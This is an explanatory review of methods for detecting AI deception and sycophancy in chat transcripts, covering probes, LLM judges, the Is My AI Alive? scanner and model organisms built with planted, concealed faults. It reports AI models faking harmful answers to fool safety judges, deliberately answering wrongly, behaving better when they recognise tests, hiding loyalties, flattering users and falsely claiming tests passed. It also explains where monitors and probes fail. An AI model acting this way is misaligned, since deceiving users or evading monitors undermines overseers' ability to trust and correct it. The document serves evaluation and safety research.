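Cooney and colleagues report that two existing families of detector scored close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings. Goyal, Cen and Ho (*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026) describe these failures as systematic, occurring especially where the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

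Some of the results are worse than chance. Moustafa and colleagues trained detectors on other kinds of lie and tested them on the denials of hazardous knowledge. Most had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19, so they usually gave the honest reply the more suspicious score. A detector trained on half of these denials and tested on the other half reached about 0.95. The signal was therefore present inside the model, but the detectors trained on other lies tended to score honest replies as lies and lies as honest. One possible reason is that "I don't know how to do that" resembles an honest refusal.

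Cooney and colleagues also found errors in the benchmark's harm-pressure labels. When Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version of those questions on Gemma 3, it often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so on purpose, which makes it doubtful that those answers were deceptive. Some of the detectors' apparent failures may therefore be errors in the labels.

Goyal and colleagues tested how well lies can be detected from text alone. For each of four open models, they trained a small neural network to separate lies from honest replies in the instructed setting, using only counts of the word fragments in the question and reply. AUROC ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, which is impressive for a method not much more complex than a phrase list. Models apparently word their answers a little differently when told to lie.

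A consumer scanner would probably not do as well. Each network was trained on up to 3,000 labelled replies by the same model to the same type of question, and cutting that to 100 lowered the AUROC by about 0.17 on average. The published figures are also for the best of 64 training runs. More importantly, the networks did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. Even with the model's internal activations and all the training data, their AUROC averaged 0.67 on new kinds, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. On harm-pressure choice, they were no better than chance for two of the models. People who paste a chat into a scanner don't know what kind of lie it might contain, so the results on unfamiliar lies are more relevant.

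### What judges missed and internal signals added

A lie about the world should be easier to catch than a lie about the model, because someone with enough expertise could check it. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examined fake answers to harmful requests. These replies sounded dangerous but contained deliberate errors that made them harmless. All eight automated judges tested mistook fakes for harmful answers, including two designed specifically to distinguish a willing answer from an accurate one. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

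These judges were looking for dangerous content, so their mistake was a false alarm. A scanner with the same gap in its knowledge could just as easily pass a fluent, false answer about drug interactions. In both cases the errors are in the text, but finding them takes knowledge of chemistry or medicine that the reply doesn't supply.

The study then tried probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

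P(deceptive) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. On three large open models, the probes flagged at least 99.6% of the faked replies and fewer than 5% of ordinary ones. That comparison is a little too easy, because the faked replies were all about dangerous subjects and the ordinary ones weren't. A probe could have scored well just by detecting the subject.

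A second test dealt with this by using mathematics problems with alarming wording and known answers. The models had already solved the same problems in harmless wording, so a new wrong answer was probably deliberate. The probes were graded by F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and is 1 for a perfect detector. They scored 0.96 on QwQ-32B but only 0.08 on the smallest model. Adjusting QwQ-32B's activations along the direction the probe had learned cut its deliberately wrong answers to 5%, which suggests the probe had found something involved in producing them.

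GPT-5 did about as well as the probes when it read the chain of thought along with the reply. Text can therefore be enough if it includes the model's reasoning and the model writes down what it is doing, but a pasted conversation often contains only the replies. The probes stopped working on models whose written reasoning didn't reflect what the models were doing, and they could be tested only on open models and in English.

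### What developers can see

Anyone with suitable hardware can run a probe on an open model, but only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to the model, can run one on a closed model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Probes would be a serious advantage if they worked reliably.

The probes in the strategic dishonesty study follow a design by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who trained their probe on factual statements from an existing dataset, paired with instructions to be honest or to deceive. According to Cooney and colleagues, the original study reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could match this figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the described method. The code set the cut-off using scores for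 individual word fragments pooled across many replies, while the described method used one average score per reply. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

In most of the experiments on these probes, the model had been told to lie, which is rarely true of the chats that worry users. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 at separating instructed deception from truthful replies, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For deception that arose without an instruction, it scored between 0.53 and 0.72. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers a likely explanation, which is that a probe can detect the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In one of its control experiments, the replies made no relevant claim and so couldn't be lies, but probes could still identify which instruction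 the model had received.

Cooney and colleagues got a similar result with models they had trained to conceal something. The Goldowsky-Dill design had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on these models. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 0.5. Another method asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and checks the answers for a pattern. Its score fell from 0.85 to 0.50. It wouldn't work on a saved transcript anyway, because the model has to answer new questions.

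Better probes may be possible. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for training a separate probe for each type of deception, although the probe matched to a type ranked among the top three for that type in only 8 of 16 cases. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that newer probes, trained on up to 152,980 examples, beat text-reading monitors on two of the three largest models it tested. Cooney and colleagues conclude that present detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but think detectors could plausibly help an investigator who also has other evidence.

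Besides examining activations, developers can monitor what a model does as well as what it says. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of documentation for software developers, describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of the company's AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks as well as talk. The system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when the agent does something consequential, such as transferring sensitive data or deleting files, and it can stop the conversation.

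Even so, OpenAI says that monitoring "can miss issues or flag legitimate activity", and that a flag means someone should review the agent's actions, not that the agent necessarily went against its instructions. The page gives no error rates, so developers can't tell from it how many problems the system misses or how many of its alerts are false. It is hard to see why the makers of a browser extension that has only the replies should claim more for its flags than OpenAI, which has the reasoning and the record of actions.

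### Harms that are visible in the text

Many users don't need to know what a chatbot believes. Someone whose chatbot repeatedly calls his business plan brilliant has a problem however the model represents the plan. Smith and colleagues accept this. They note concerns that flattering chatbots may amplify delusional thinking in vulnerable users, but they leave sycophancy out of their argument because researchers can measure it from behaviour and developers can train against it. Their doubts about labels apply to strategic deception and shouldn't count against a tool that only claims to find excessive praise.

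A scanner can treat claims of sentience in much the same way. Suppose a lonely user types that he is going to bed, and the chatbot answers, "Please don't. It really hurts me when you leave." The scanner could accurately report that the chatbot claimed to feel pain just as the user was trying to leave, which is probably what he most needs to notice. Calling the claim deceptive would require evidence of what the model represents about its own feelings, and even calling it false would require taking a position on whether chatbots can feel anything.

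The same approach works for some of the harder examples. If a chatbot writes "I ran all the tests and they passed," a scanner can flag that the chat contains no test output, so the user can ask for it, even though the scanner can't determine whether the statement is a lie. It could also flag that a reply about an emergency fund leaves out how quickly the money is available, though it can't determine why the chatbot omitted the 90-day notice period.

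Some tools claim to do more than describe a conversation's text. Yar's top verdict, for instance, is a claim about why the chatbot wrote the reply, which the wording alone can't establish. A verdict such as "This reply praises your plan five times and names no risks" would be easier to defend and more useful to the reader, though two careful people could still disagree about whether the praise was deserved.

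## How well automated labels agree with human raters

It helps to know how often people agree with one another before asking how often a program's labels match theirs. The most detailed evidence on troubling chats comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The paper used a language model to label real conversations that had gone badly, checked a sample of the labels by hand, and published the error counts for each label. A consumer website, Is My AI Alive?, now uses the paper's definitions.

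### Labelling 391,562 messages

The researchers collected chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Some logs came through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. Several users had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient, and one thought they had invented faster-than-light travel.

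The team wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot does in a single message. The codes cover sycophancy, delusional content, relationships, mental health and harm, and each has a written definition with examples. For instance, the code for grand significance applies when a chatbot tells a user that his ideas have historical or cosmic importance, but not when it offers ordinary encouragement. The team started with 53 codes and revised them over three rounds, labelling messages by hand, comparing those labels with a model's and rewriting the definitions.

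Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then labelled the full set. For each code, it read one message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched the definition. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the team raised the cut-off to 9 for the codes about harm and a few others to reduce false alarms.

To check the labels, the researchers took ten messages that Gemini had flagged and ten chosen at random for each code, 560 in all. Three of them read each message without seeing Gemini's label, and they treated the majority vote as the correct answer.

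| | Majority said yes | Majority said no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini flagged | 183 | 116 | 299 |
| Gemini did not flag | 8 | 253 | 261 |
| Total | 191 | 369 | 560 |

Gemini matched the majority of human raters on 436 of the 560 messages, or 77.9%. It flagged 53% of the messages and the majority flagged 34%, so by chance they would both say yes to about 18% and both say no to about 31%, which totals 49% agreement. Gemini's actual agreement was 29 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 51, which corresponds to its kappa of 0.566.

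The human raters' agreement with one another was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Moore and colleagues call Gemini's agreement with the raters' majority comparable, which is slightly generous to Gemini. The majority label of three people is more consistent than any one person's, because the other two can outvote a careless reading. A model as reliable as a single rater should therefore agree with the majority more often than the raters agree with each other, but Gemini agreed a little less.

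The human figure is probably on the high side too. All seven raters co-wrote the paper and knew the codebook well, yet they were unanimous on only 74% of the messages. People new to the definitions would presumably agree less often.

### Why 77.9% isn't the accuracy a user would get

Half of the test messages were chosen because Gemini had flagged them. This is a sensible way to find enough examples of rare behaviour, but it makes Gemini look much better at detecting that behaviour than it is.

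Suppose, for example, that 200 of 10,000 messages are bad, and a scanner flags 100 of these and nothing else, missing half of the bad messages. A researcher then checks the 100 flagged messages and another 100 chosen at random. The random ones will contain about two bad messages, one that the scanner caught and one that it missed. In the combined sample, the scanner appears to have caught 101 of 102 bad messages.

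Moore and colleagues report results for the two halves separately. Across all 560 messages, Gemini caught 96% of those that the majority said yes to, but in the random half it caught only 19 of 25 (76%). It also flagged 30 messages in that half that the majority rejected, so the majority agreed with only 19 of its 49 flags there (39%). With so few flags, the true share could plausibly be from about a quarter to a half.

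Accuracy in the random half was 87.1%, and kappa was 0.448. The accuracy is higher than 77.9%, but this doesn't show that the labels were better, because the majority of raters said no to 255 of the 280 messages. A program that never flagged anything would have scored 91%.

Even the random half doesn't show how the method would perform on an ordinary person's chats. Those messages came from the logs of people who had been through a crisis, and the team had left out any log with no sign of delusion, so there were no healthy conversations for comparison. A novelist's chat about a sentient machine might well receive many of the same codes, and the study can't show how often.

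The researchers aimed to describe what happened in these logs, and they say they don't suggest using the codes to classify conversations as delusional or not. Because of the false alarms, they recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for picking out messages for a person to read.

### Which labels worked

The overall kappa also hides very large differences between codes. The table shows nine of the 28, with 20 messages checked for each.

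| What the message does | Kappa among people | Kappa, Gemini and majority | Flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.93 | 0.90 | 9 of 10 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 0.79 | 0.89 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 0.60 | 0.90 | 11 of 12 |
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 0.54 | 0.50 | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot sums up what the user said | 0.74 | 0.36 | 3 of 9 |
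| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.88 | 0.30 | 3 of 10 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 0.38 | 0.25 | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 0.17 | 0.24 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0 of 2 |

A negative kappa means less agreement than expected by chance. With 20 messages per code, all these figures are rough. For the code about abilities, the paper's discussion gives 0.08 for Gemini and 0.45 for the raters, which don't match the figures in its appendix.

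The codes that worked best mostly concern things that people and chatbots state outright, such as "I love you" or "I have no one to talk to". A reader applying the code about abilities has to know what the chatbot can really do, and one applying the code for grand significance has to decide where encouragement ends and grandeur begins. A scanner that reports declarations of love is therefore much more reliable than one that reports grandiosity, even if both use the same model and codebook.

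Moore and colleagues report that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. If people would uphold only 4 in 13 of those flags, the true figure would be about 12%, although 13 flags is a very small sample to base a correction on. The finding that chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of messages seems much more reliable.

The human raters may sometimes have been wrong. All three rejected one message that Gemini had labelled as a summary of the user's words. On review, the researchers thought Gemini might be right, and suggested that language models may be better than people at spotting summaries. They also thought two raters had wrongly passed a message in which a chatbot claimed to feel the user's body. So some of Gemini's 116 apparent false alarms are probably correct labels, though other examples from the same review were clear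 mistakes. For instance, Gemini flagged "Put the knife down if you can" as discouraging violence against others, when the message seemed to be about self-harm.

Two of the researchers read every message flagged for the two most sensitive codes. They upheld 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). In the smaller check, people had upheld 8 of 10 flags for each code, which considerably overstated the violence code's accuracy. The full review covered only flagged messages, so it doesn't show how many relevant messages Gemini missed. Moore and colleagues point out that people use many euphemisms for suicide, and a cut-off of 9 out of 10 would tend to exclude the vaguer ones.

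### From the codebook to a website

Justin Stimatze, an independent software developer, runs Is My AI Alive? with his own money. He discloses far more than most makers of transcript scanners do. He describes the method in *How the Analysis Works* and publishes the source code and the full instructions he gives the model.

When a user submits a conversation, a script in the browser first searches the user's messages for phrases such as "want to die" and shows crisis helplines if it finds one. The site then divides the chat into turns and sends it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model made by Anthropic, with instructions that contain the 28 codes and seven more that Stimatze wrote. The user gets back a list of findings, each with the message it refers to, the name of a pattern, a reason and a confidence label. Every results page also shows the helplines, whatever the script or Haiku finds, so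 users see them even if the labels are wrong.

The study's definitions carry over well to the site because they are specific, come with examples, and have agreement figures that show which ones people can apply consistently. Gemini's error rates don't apply, because the site uses a different model, Haiku. Stimatze acknowledges that he hasn't tested Haiku on the messages that Moore and colleagues used, and says he doesn't claim parity. Further down the same page, however, he writes that Haiku's performance is "in a similar range", and gives no measurement. He has started to assemble his own test set. An outsider might struggle to repeat the original test, since the researchers aren't releasing the full logs.

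The task has changed as well as the model. Gemini checked one message against one code at a time, with three earlier messages for context, while Haiku receives the whole conversation and 35 codes together. Stimatze's version of the codebook also trims some of the clauses that tell the labeller to ignore text meant for someone else. Without such a clause, a model might flag a chatbot for romantic interest because it had drafted a love poem for the user's wife. When Anthropic's service is unavailable or over budget, the site matches phrases instead, so the same chat could be labelled by two very different methods on different days. The phrase-matching results appear in the same layout, under a banner explaining the change.

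Stimatze caps each confidence label according to the kappa among human raters. Codes above 0.7 can receive "high", those from 0.4 to 0.7 can receive at most "medium", and those below 0.4 receive "low". But human kappa measures how clear a definition is to people, while the user wants to know how often the software is right. The eight codes that qualify for "high" include facilitating violence, where people upheld 3 of Gemini's 10 flags, and summing up the user's words, where they upheld 3 of 9. Romantic interest can't rise above "medium", although people upheld 11 of 12 flags. Basing the cap on the lower of the human and model kappas would at least keep the first two codes from receiving "high", though the site would still need Haiku's figures in place of Gemini's.

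A single rating can also change a ceiling. The code for summing up the user's words had a kappa of 0.739 on 20 messages. If one rater had said yes to a message that all three rejected, the kappa would have been 0.64 and the ceiling "medium".

Nobody has measured agreement on Stimatze's seven added codes, so he rates them "medium" at most. But a code gets "low" if people were tested on it and agreed poorly, so an untested code can rank above one with a known weakness. "Low" would be a safer default for untested codes.

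He also treats it as stronger evidence when a code from each set flags the same passage, and calls this "cross-codebook validation". But the two sets aren't independent, because the same model applies both in a single reading and some of the codes overlap by design. A chatbot that writes "I love you" will match both his code for attachment and the researchers' code for romantic interest, which cover nearly the same thing. If Haiku misread a line of fiction as sincere, both codes would probably be wrong.

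An earlier version of the site gave single-number summaries. Stimatze removed them because they encouraged misreading, and the current version doesn't score severity or rank the user, the chatbot or the conversation. This was a good decision, because a total would have combined flags that people nearly always uphold with flags that they usually reject. The site's other pages don't fully reflect the change, since ismyaialive's *About This Project* still lists "agreement rates" among the things the analysis shows. It also says that nobody has clinically validated the tool.

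### Changing the judge

Several studies have given different LLM judges the same instructions and material, which shows how much replacing one model with another changes the labels. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared four judges on 300 conversations and found that any two disagreed on 10% to 22% of them. Most disagreements were over borderline cases, in which the chatbot was somewhere between staying neutral and leaning towards one side.

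Disagreement over deception can be greater. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had four judges apply the same rubric to 600 responses. Their main judge, GPT-5-Nano, agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 81.7% of them, for a kappa of 0.63. It agreed with Gemini 3.8 Flash on only 69.5%, for a kappa of 0.39, so replacing GPT-5-Nano with Gemini would have changed nearly a third of the verdicts.

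Changing the judge can also distort comparisons between chatbots. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) asked language models to write the user's side of a conversation and had a judge decide whether each message was a genuine follow-up. It replaced a small judge, GPT-5.4-nano, with the larger GPT-5.4-mini after checks that included two rounds of blinded human review. The earlier results shrank under the new judge, by quite different amounts for different models. Without those checks, some models would have seemed to change their behaviour when only the judge had changed.

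These results don't show that Haiku is worse than Gemini at applying the codebook, and it could be better. But the differences are too large to simply assume which model is better.

### A judge with more to go on

The main judge in *Confidently Deceptive* appears to have done much better than Gemini did for Moore and colleagues. Asad and colleagues compared its verdicts with the majority label from human annotators, who labelled 231 responses between them. When the judge called a response deceptive, people agreed 94.4% of the time, and it caught 88.9% of the responses that people considered deceptive, for an F1 of 0.916. Those figures imply a kappa of about 0.75.

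The judge had more information than a browser extension would have. For every response, it received the original question, the model's private reasoning, the final answer and a reference from the benchmark. Depending on the benchmark, the reference was a true statement, the honest course of action or the ethical choice. The researchers used open models whose reasoning they could read. A pasted chat usually lacks both the reasoning and the reference.

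The missing reasoning matters because the rubric requires the judge to identify who would be misled, what false belief they would form, and what evidence shows that this was deliberate. Neither a wrong answer nor a confident tone is enough. The judge must return "none" if the evidence doesn't separate deception from an honest mistake, so a judge that followed the rubric but saw only the final answer would have to return "none" for many of the lies it now catches. A scanner that gives such answers a high deception score must be using a looser standard, and the 0.916 would not measure its accuracy.

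The human annotators, 22 students from computer science, engineering and political science, had the same advantage because they also saw the reasoning. The researchers excluded any response labelled "Unclear", which is a normal way to get clean labels but leaves out the cases a worried user would find hardest to judge. More than two thirds of the remaining responses were deceptive according to the human labels, which also makes a flag more likely to be right. Asad and colleagues caution that "agreement between judges is not accuracy", because nobody knows for certain which of the 600 responses in their comparison of judges were deceptive.

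The annotators also rated how confident each response sounded on a scale of 1 to 10. The responses they considered deceptive sounded slightly less confident on average (7.44) than the others (7.85), although several scanners treat an overconfident tone as a warning sign. Such a tone may still be a useful sign of unsupported claims.

### Judges of sycophancy

Results for sycophancy fall in a similar range. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o to decide whether a response to a personal dilemma suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. On 300 responses, GPT-4o matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63. The annotators agreed with one another 75.2% of the time. The higher figure for GPT-4o doesn't show that it outperformed people, because it was again compared with the majority label, which is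 steadier than one annotator's.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of unhealthy patterns in chatbot behaviour, avoided that problem by comparing its judge with each annotator individually. For 90 examples, the judge decided whether a response committed one specified violation. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the annotators, close to the 0.76 among the annotators themselves. But the question was narrow, since the judge and the annotators were told which violation to look for. A scanner that searches a long chat for anything suspicious has a harder task.

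Automated labels can match human labels much more often when the categories are broader. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. Two experts and an AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, sorted what happened to the chatbot's original claim into four categories. The judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, and the experts' kappa with each other was 0.54. The study takes this as a sign that the categories were hard to separate, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because the judge chose the same category for only 44.9% of the responses on which the two experts agreed. That figure rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four categories to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim. A consumer tool is therefore likely to be more dependable when it reports that a chatbot dropped its claim after an objection than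 when it makes finer distinctions about how the chatbot gave in.

People also have trouble judging degrees of sycophancy. In *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026), three researchers looked for manipulative patterns in 24 pieces of creative writing help. They often noticed sycophancy but disagreed about how much agreeableness was too much. Their kappa was low partly because most of their labels were "yes", which raises the agreement expected by chance. A low kappa therefore doesn't always mean raters answered at random, and it helps to check the raw counts before dismissing a label.

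### Do judges favour their own family?

A user of Is My AI Alive? may well paste in a conversation with Claude, which another Claude model will assess. Stimatze's answer to the worry about bias is that the same technology behaves differently under different instructions, as a friend might when asked to review your work. Research supports both sides. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier findings that judges recognise and favour text they have written themselves, and that they may do so because the text is familiar rather than because it comes from the same model family. A judge could therefore be lenient towards any chatbot that writes the way it does.

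*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested for this bias in sycophancy labels. Three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored the same responses from a range of models, including some from their own families. The researchers then subtracted each judge's general strictness and each model's general tendency towards sycophancy. If the Claude judge flagged five percentage points more of every model's responses than the other judges did, only a further difference on Claude's own responses would count as bias. The only family-specific effect was that the Claude judge was slightly stricter with Claude, which is the opposite of favouritism. This is one test with three judges, but it suggests that favouritism is a smaller problem for sycophancy labels than the choice of judge.

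*The Granularity Gap* (2026) used a Gemini model to score other Gemini models for sycophancy, despite acknowledging that this could bias the scores. Its human check concentrated on 73 responses for which the judge's repeated votes had differed most. *DarkBench* (2025), which tests chatbots for manipulative design, used judge models from three companies and compared how each scored its own model family.

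A consumer tool could do the same and show the user when the judges disagreed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families matched human raters better than one large judge. But a panel wouldn't catch mistakes that all its members share, such as the one all eight judges made in the strategic dishonesty study.

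## Tests on models with known faults

Researchers can deliberately train a model to have a known fault and test detection methods on it, instead of relying on human raters for labels. Such a model is called a model organism, a term from biology, where a laboratory might breed mice with a particular mutation. If researchers have trained a chatbot to invent citations, they know what is wrong with it before they run a detector on its replies.

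### How researchers build a faulty model

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 of these models. They first chose 14 behaviours, several of which resemble what transcript scanners claim to detect. These include flattering every user, agreeing with users who are wrong, steering conversations towards emotional attachment, and becoming much peppier as a conversation goes on, which is a kind of drift. Other behaviours are harder to notice, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

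They then trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, in two ways. Some copies learned from 3,000 chats that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary chats to keep the model otherwise normal. Other copies learned the behaviour without seeing any demonstrations, from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had behaved this way.

Many of the models confessed when asked, which would have made them too easy to catch. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used two methods to train them further not to confess. The milder method trained the model to imitate replies with the confession edited out, while the stronger one also penalised the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

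The team also checked that the training had worked. They gave each model 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behaviour, gave the original Llama the same scenarios, and had another language model score the replies. All 56 trained models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original did.

### Why the original model matters

Comparing a model with the original can also show that the original already had the "planted" fault, as Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) found in *Bloom*. Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a behaviour the researcher has described. One language model invents scenarios and plays the user, and another scores each conversation from 1 to 10.

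Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom on ten altered versions of two Claude models. They altered the models with hidden instructions instead of training, which is quicker, but the result is closer to a model playing a role than to one with a fault of its own. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its unaltered counterpart, without showing the instructions to the models that played the user and the judge. Then they compared how often the altered and unaltered models scored 7 or more.

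Bloom separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so Bloom's results for both seem correct. Without the unaltered model for comparison, they would have counted this as a tenth success and attributed the self-promotion to their instruction, when Claude already had the habit.

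Gupta and colleagues also scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 possible judges. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Both models had an advantage because the researchers had studied their mistakes to refine the judge's instructions. Opus agreed with the human scorers most often on the lowest and highest scores and less often on the middle ones, where a worried user would most want help.

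Telling two models apart over 50 conversations is much easier than judging one conversation. Suppose a faulty model gets a high flattery score in 60% of its chats and the original gets one in 20%. Fifty chats from each would give about 30 high scores against 10, and the faulty model would almost always have more. But if someone pastes in a single chat that is equally likely to have come from either model, a high score means a 75% chance that it came from the faulty one, and a low score still leaves a 33% chance. Bloom's nine successes are therefore good evidence that it can compare models, but they are little help in deciding how far to trust one score.

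### Petri and a test by outsiders

Petri, which Anthropic released two months before Bloom, is designed for broader exploration. A researcher describes a situation, an "auditor" model acts it out with the chatbot over many turns, and a judge scores the result on dozens of dimensions, including deception of the user. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another approach if the first fails.

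The evidence in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is mostly about whether judges agree with one another. In preliminary experiments, when the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic cautions that the judge may miss subtle misalignment and flag harmless behaviour, and tells researchers to check a sample of transcripts by hand.

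Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) instead tries to make tests harder to recognise, because models often recognise a test and may behave better during it. More realistic scenarios produced a median drop of 47.3% in how often Claude models showed signs of recognising a test. That makes the conversations better evidence of normal behaviour, but it doesn't test whether the judge scores them correctly, and Anthropic reports no trial on models with known faults. Anthropic has since built Bloom into Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that the tool is independent of any AI company.

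In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models with versions of the same size whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. They first tested their own tool, SimpleAudit, on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law. Its scores separated the two kinds of model with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00, as long as the models acting as auditor and judge were large enough. Petri 2.0 did at least as well on its "concerning" dimension, with an AUROC above 0.99.

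The task behind these impressive figures was fairly easy, because a model that no longer refuses anything differs from the original much more obviously than one that flatters a little too much. "Concerning" was picked from 38 dimensions to show that at least one would work, and some of the others failed. As with Bloom, the scores described models, not single chats. Each SimpleAudit score was an average over all eight scenarios, yet a single run on an ordinary model still typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100.

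Gautam and colleagues also found that small judges often gave mild ratings to things that GPT-5, their reference, rated as serious. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, did this 44% of the time, compared with about 10% for the two largest local judges. A scanner that uses a small model to save money, or to run on the user's own computer, might have the same weakness. Gautam and colleagues caution that passing their tests shows only that a tool responds to real differences between models, not that its scores reflect safety in actual use.

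### What an investigator can do that a scanner can't

Sheshadri and colleagues used the AuditBench models to compare methods of finding hidden faults. They had an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model. The agent could chat with the model, give it new instructions and start again any number of times, as long as it wrote no more than 25,000 tokens (word fragments) itself. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows how often the agent succeeded with ordinary chat alone and with extra tools.

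| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus bulk text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus bulk sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus bulk prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model a short piece of plain text, such as "Dear", and lets it continue. Sampling user messages has the model write the user's side of the conversation. Prefilling supplies the first few words of the model's reply and lets it finish. In the bulk versions, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. This made a large difference because the agent rarely used the tools well on its own.

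One of the faulty models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and balanced feedback to everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. When it got the model to write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested users from different companies and spotted the favouritism. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another.

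If a chatbot praised an Anthropic employee's research, a scanner could accurately report from the chat that the reply contained no criticism. To learn why, she would need to have a second conversation without mentioning her employer.

Even the agent, which had ten guesses and had been told there was something to find, failed in nearly two thirds of its runs when it had only ordinary chat. A scanner usually gets one conversation, in which the user wasn't trying to expose anything. The agent did reliably identify flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion by chatting, because they appear in ordinary replies. Scanners therefore have a much better chance of detecting these faults than of detecting secret loyalties.

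Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use text completion, it never did. Tools could also distract the agent from better leads. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. They found the fault in the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found the fault in the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60 without them.

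The agent could also misread good evidence. Petri's summaries of the increasingly peppy model directly described its rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour. Honesty steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations to push it towards honest answers, often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up.

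These experiments can't measure false alarms properly, because every model the agent investigated had a planted fault. An agent that suspected every model of having a fault would not have been penalized. Consumer scanners mostly read chats from models without planted faults, so a useful test would also need to include the original Llama.

### Making labelled chats for a scanner

Sheshadri and colleagues designed these models for investigators, but they could also be used to produce finished chats for testing scanners. The simplest method would be to send the same opening messages to a faulty model and to the original, save both sets of replies, and run the scanner on them unlabelled. If the opening messages differed, a scanner might score well just by picking up on the difference in subject.

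A tester could start without running the models, because Sheshadri and colleagues have published their training data, which includes 6,000 chats for each behaviour. Someone would first have to read the chats and label what each one contains. Some of the 3,000 scenarios written for each behaviour are borderline cases in which it shouldn't appear, and the "ordinary" chats for the flattering model may well contain flattery, since that model is meant to flatter everyone.

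Chats in which a faulty model behaves normally are especially useful because they show that the correct label depends on what the scanner claims to detect. Suppose the model that favours Anthropic employees gives a schoolteacher a fair assessment of her lesson plan. A scanner for excessive praise should label this chat "harmless". If the scanner claims to detect misaligned models, the same label is a miss, even though no reader could have found the fault in this chat. Testers therefore have to decide which claim they are testing before they label any chats, and a maker who advertises both should expect two different error rates.

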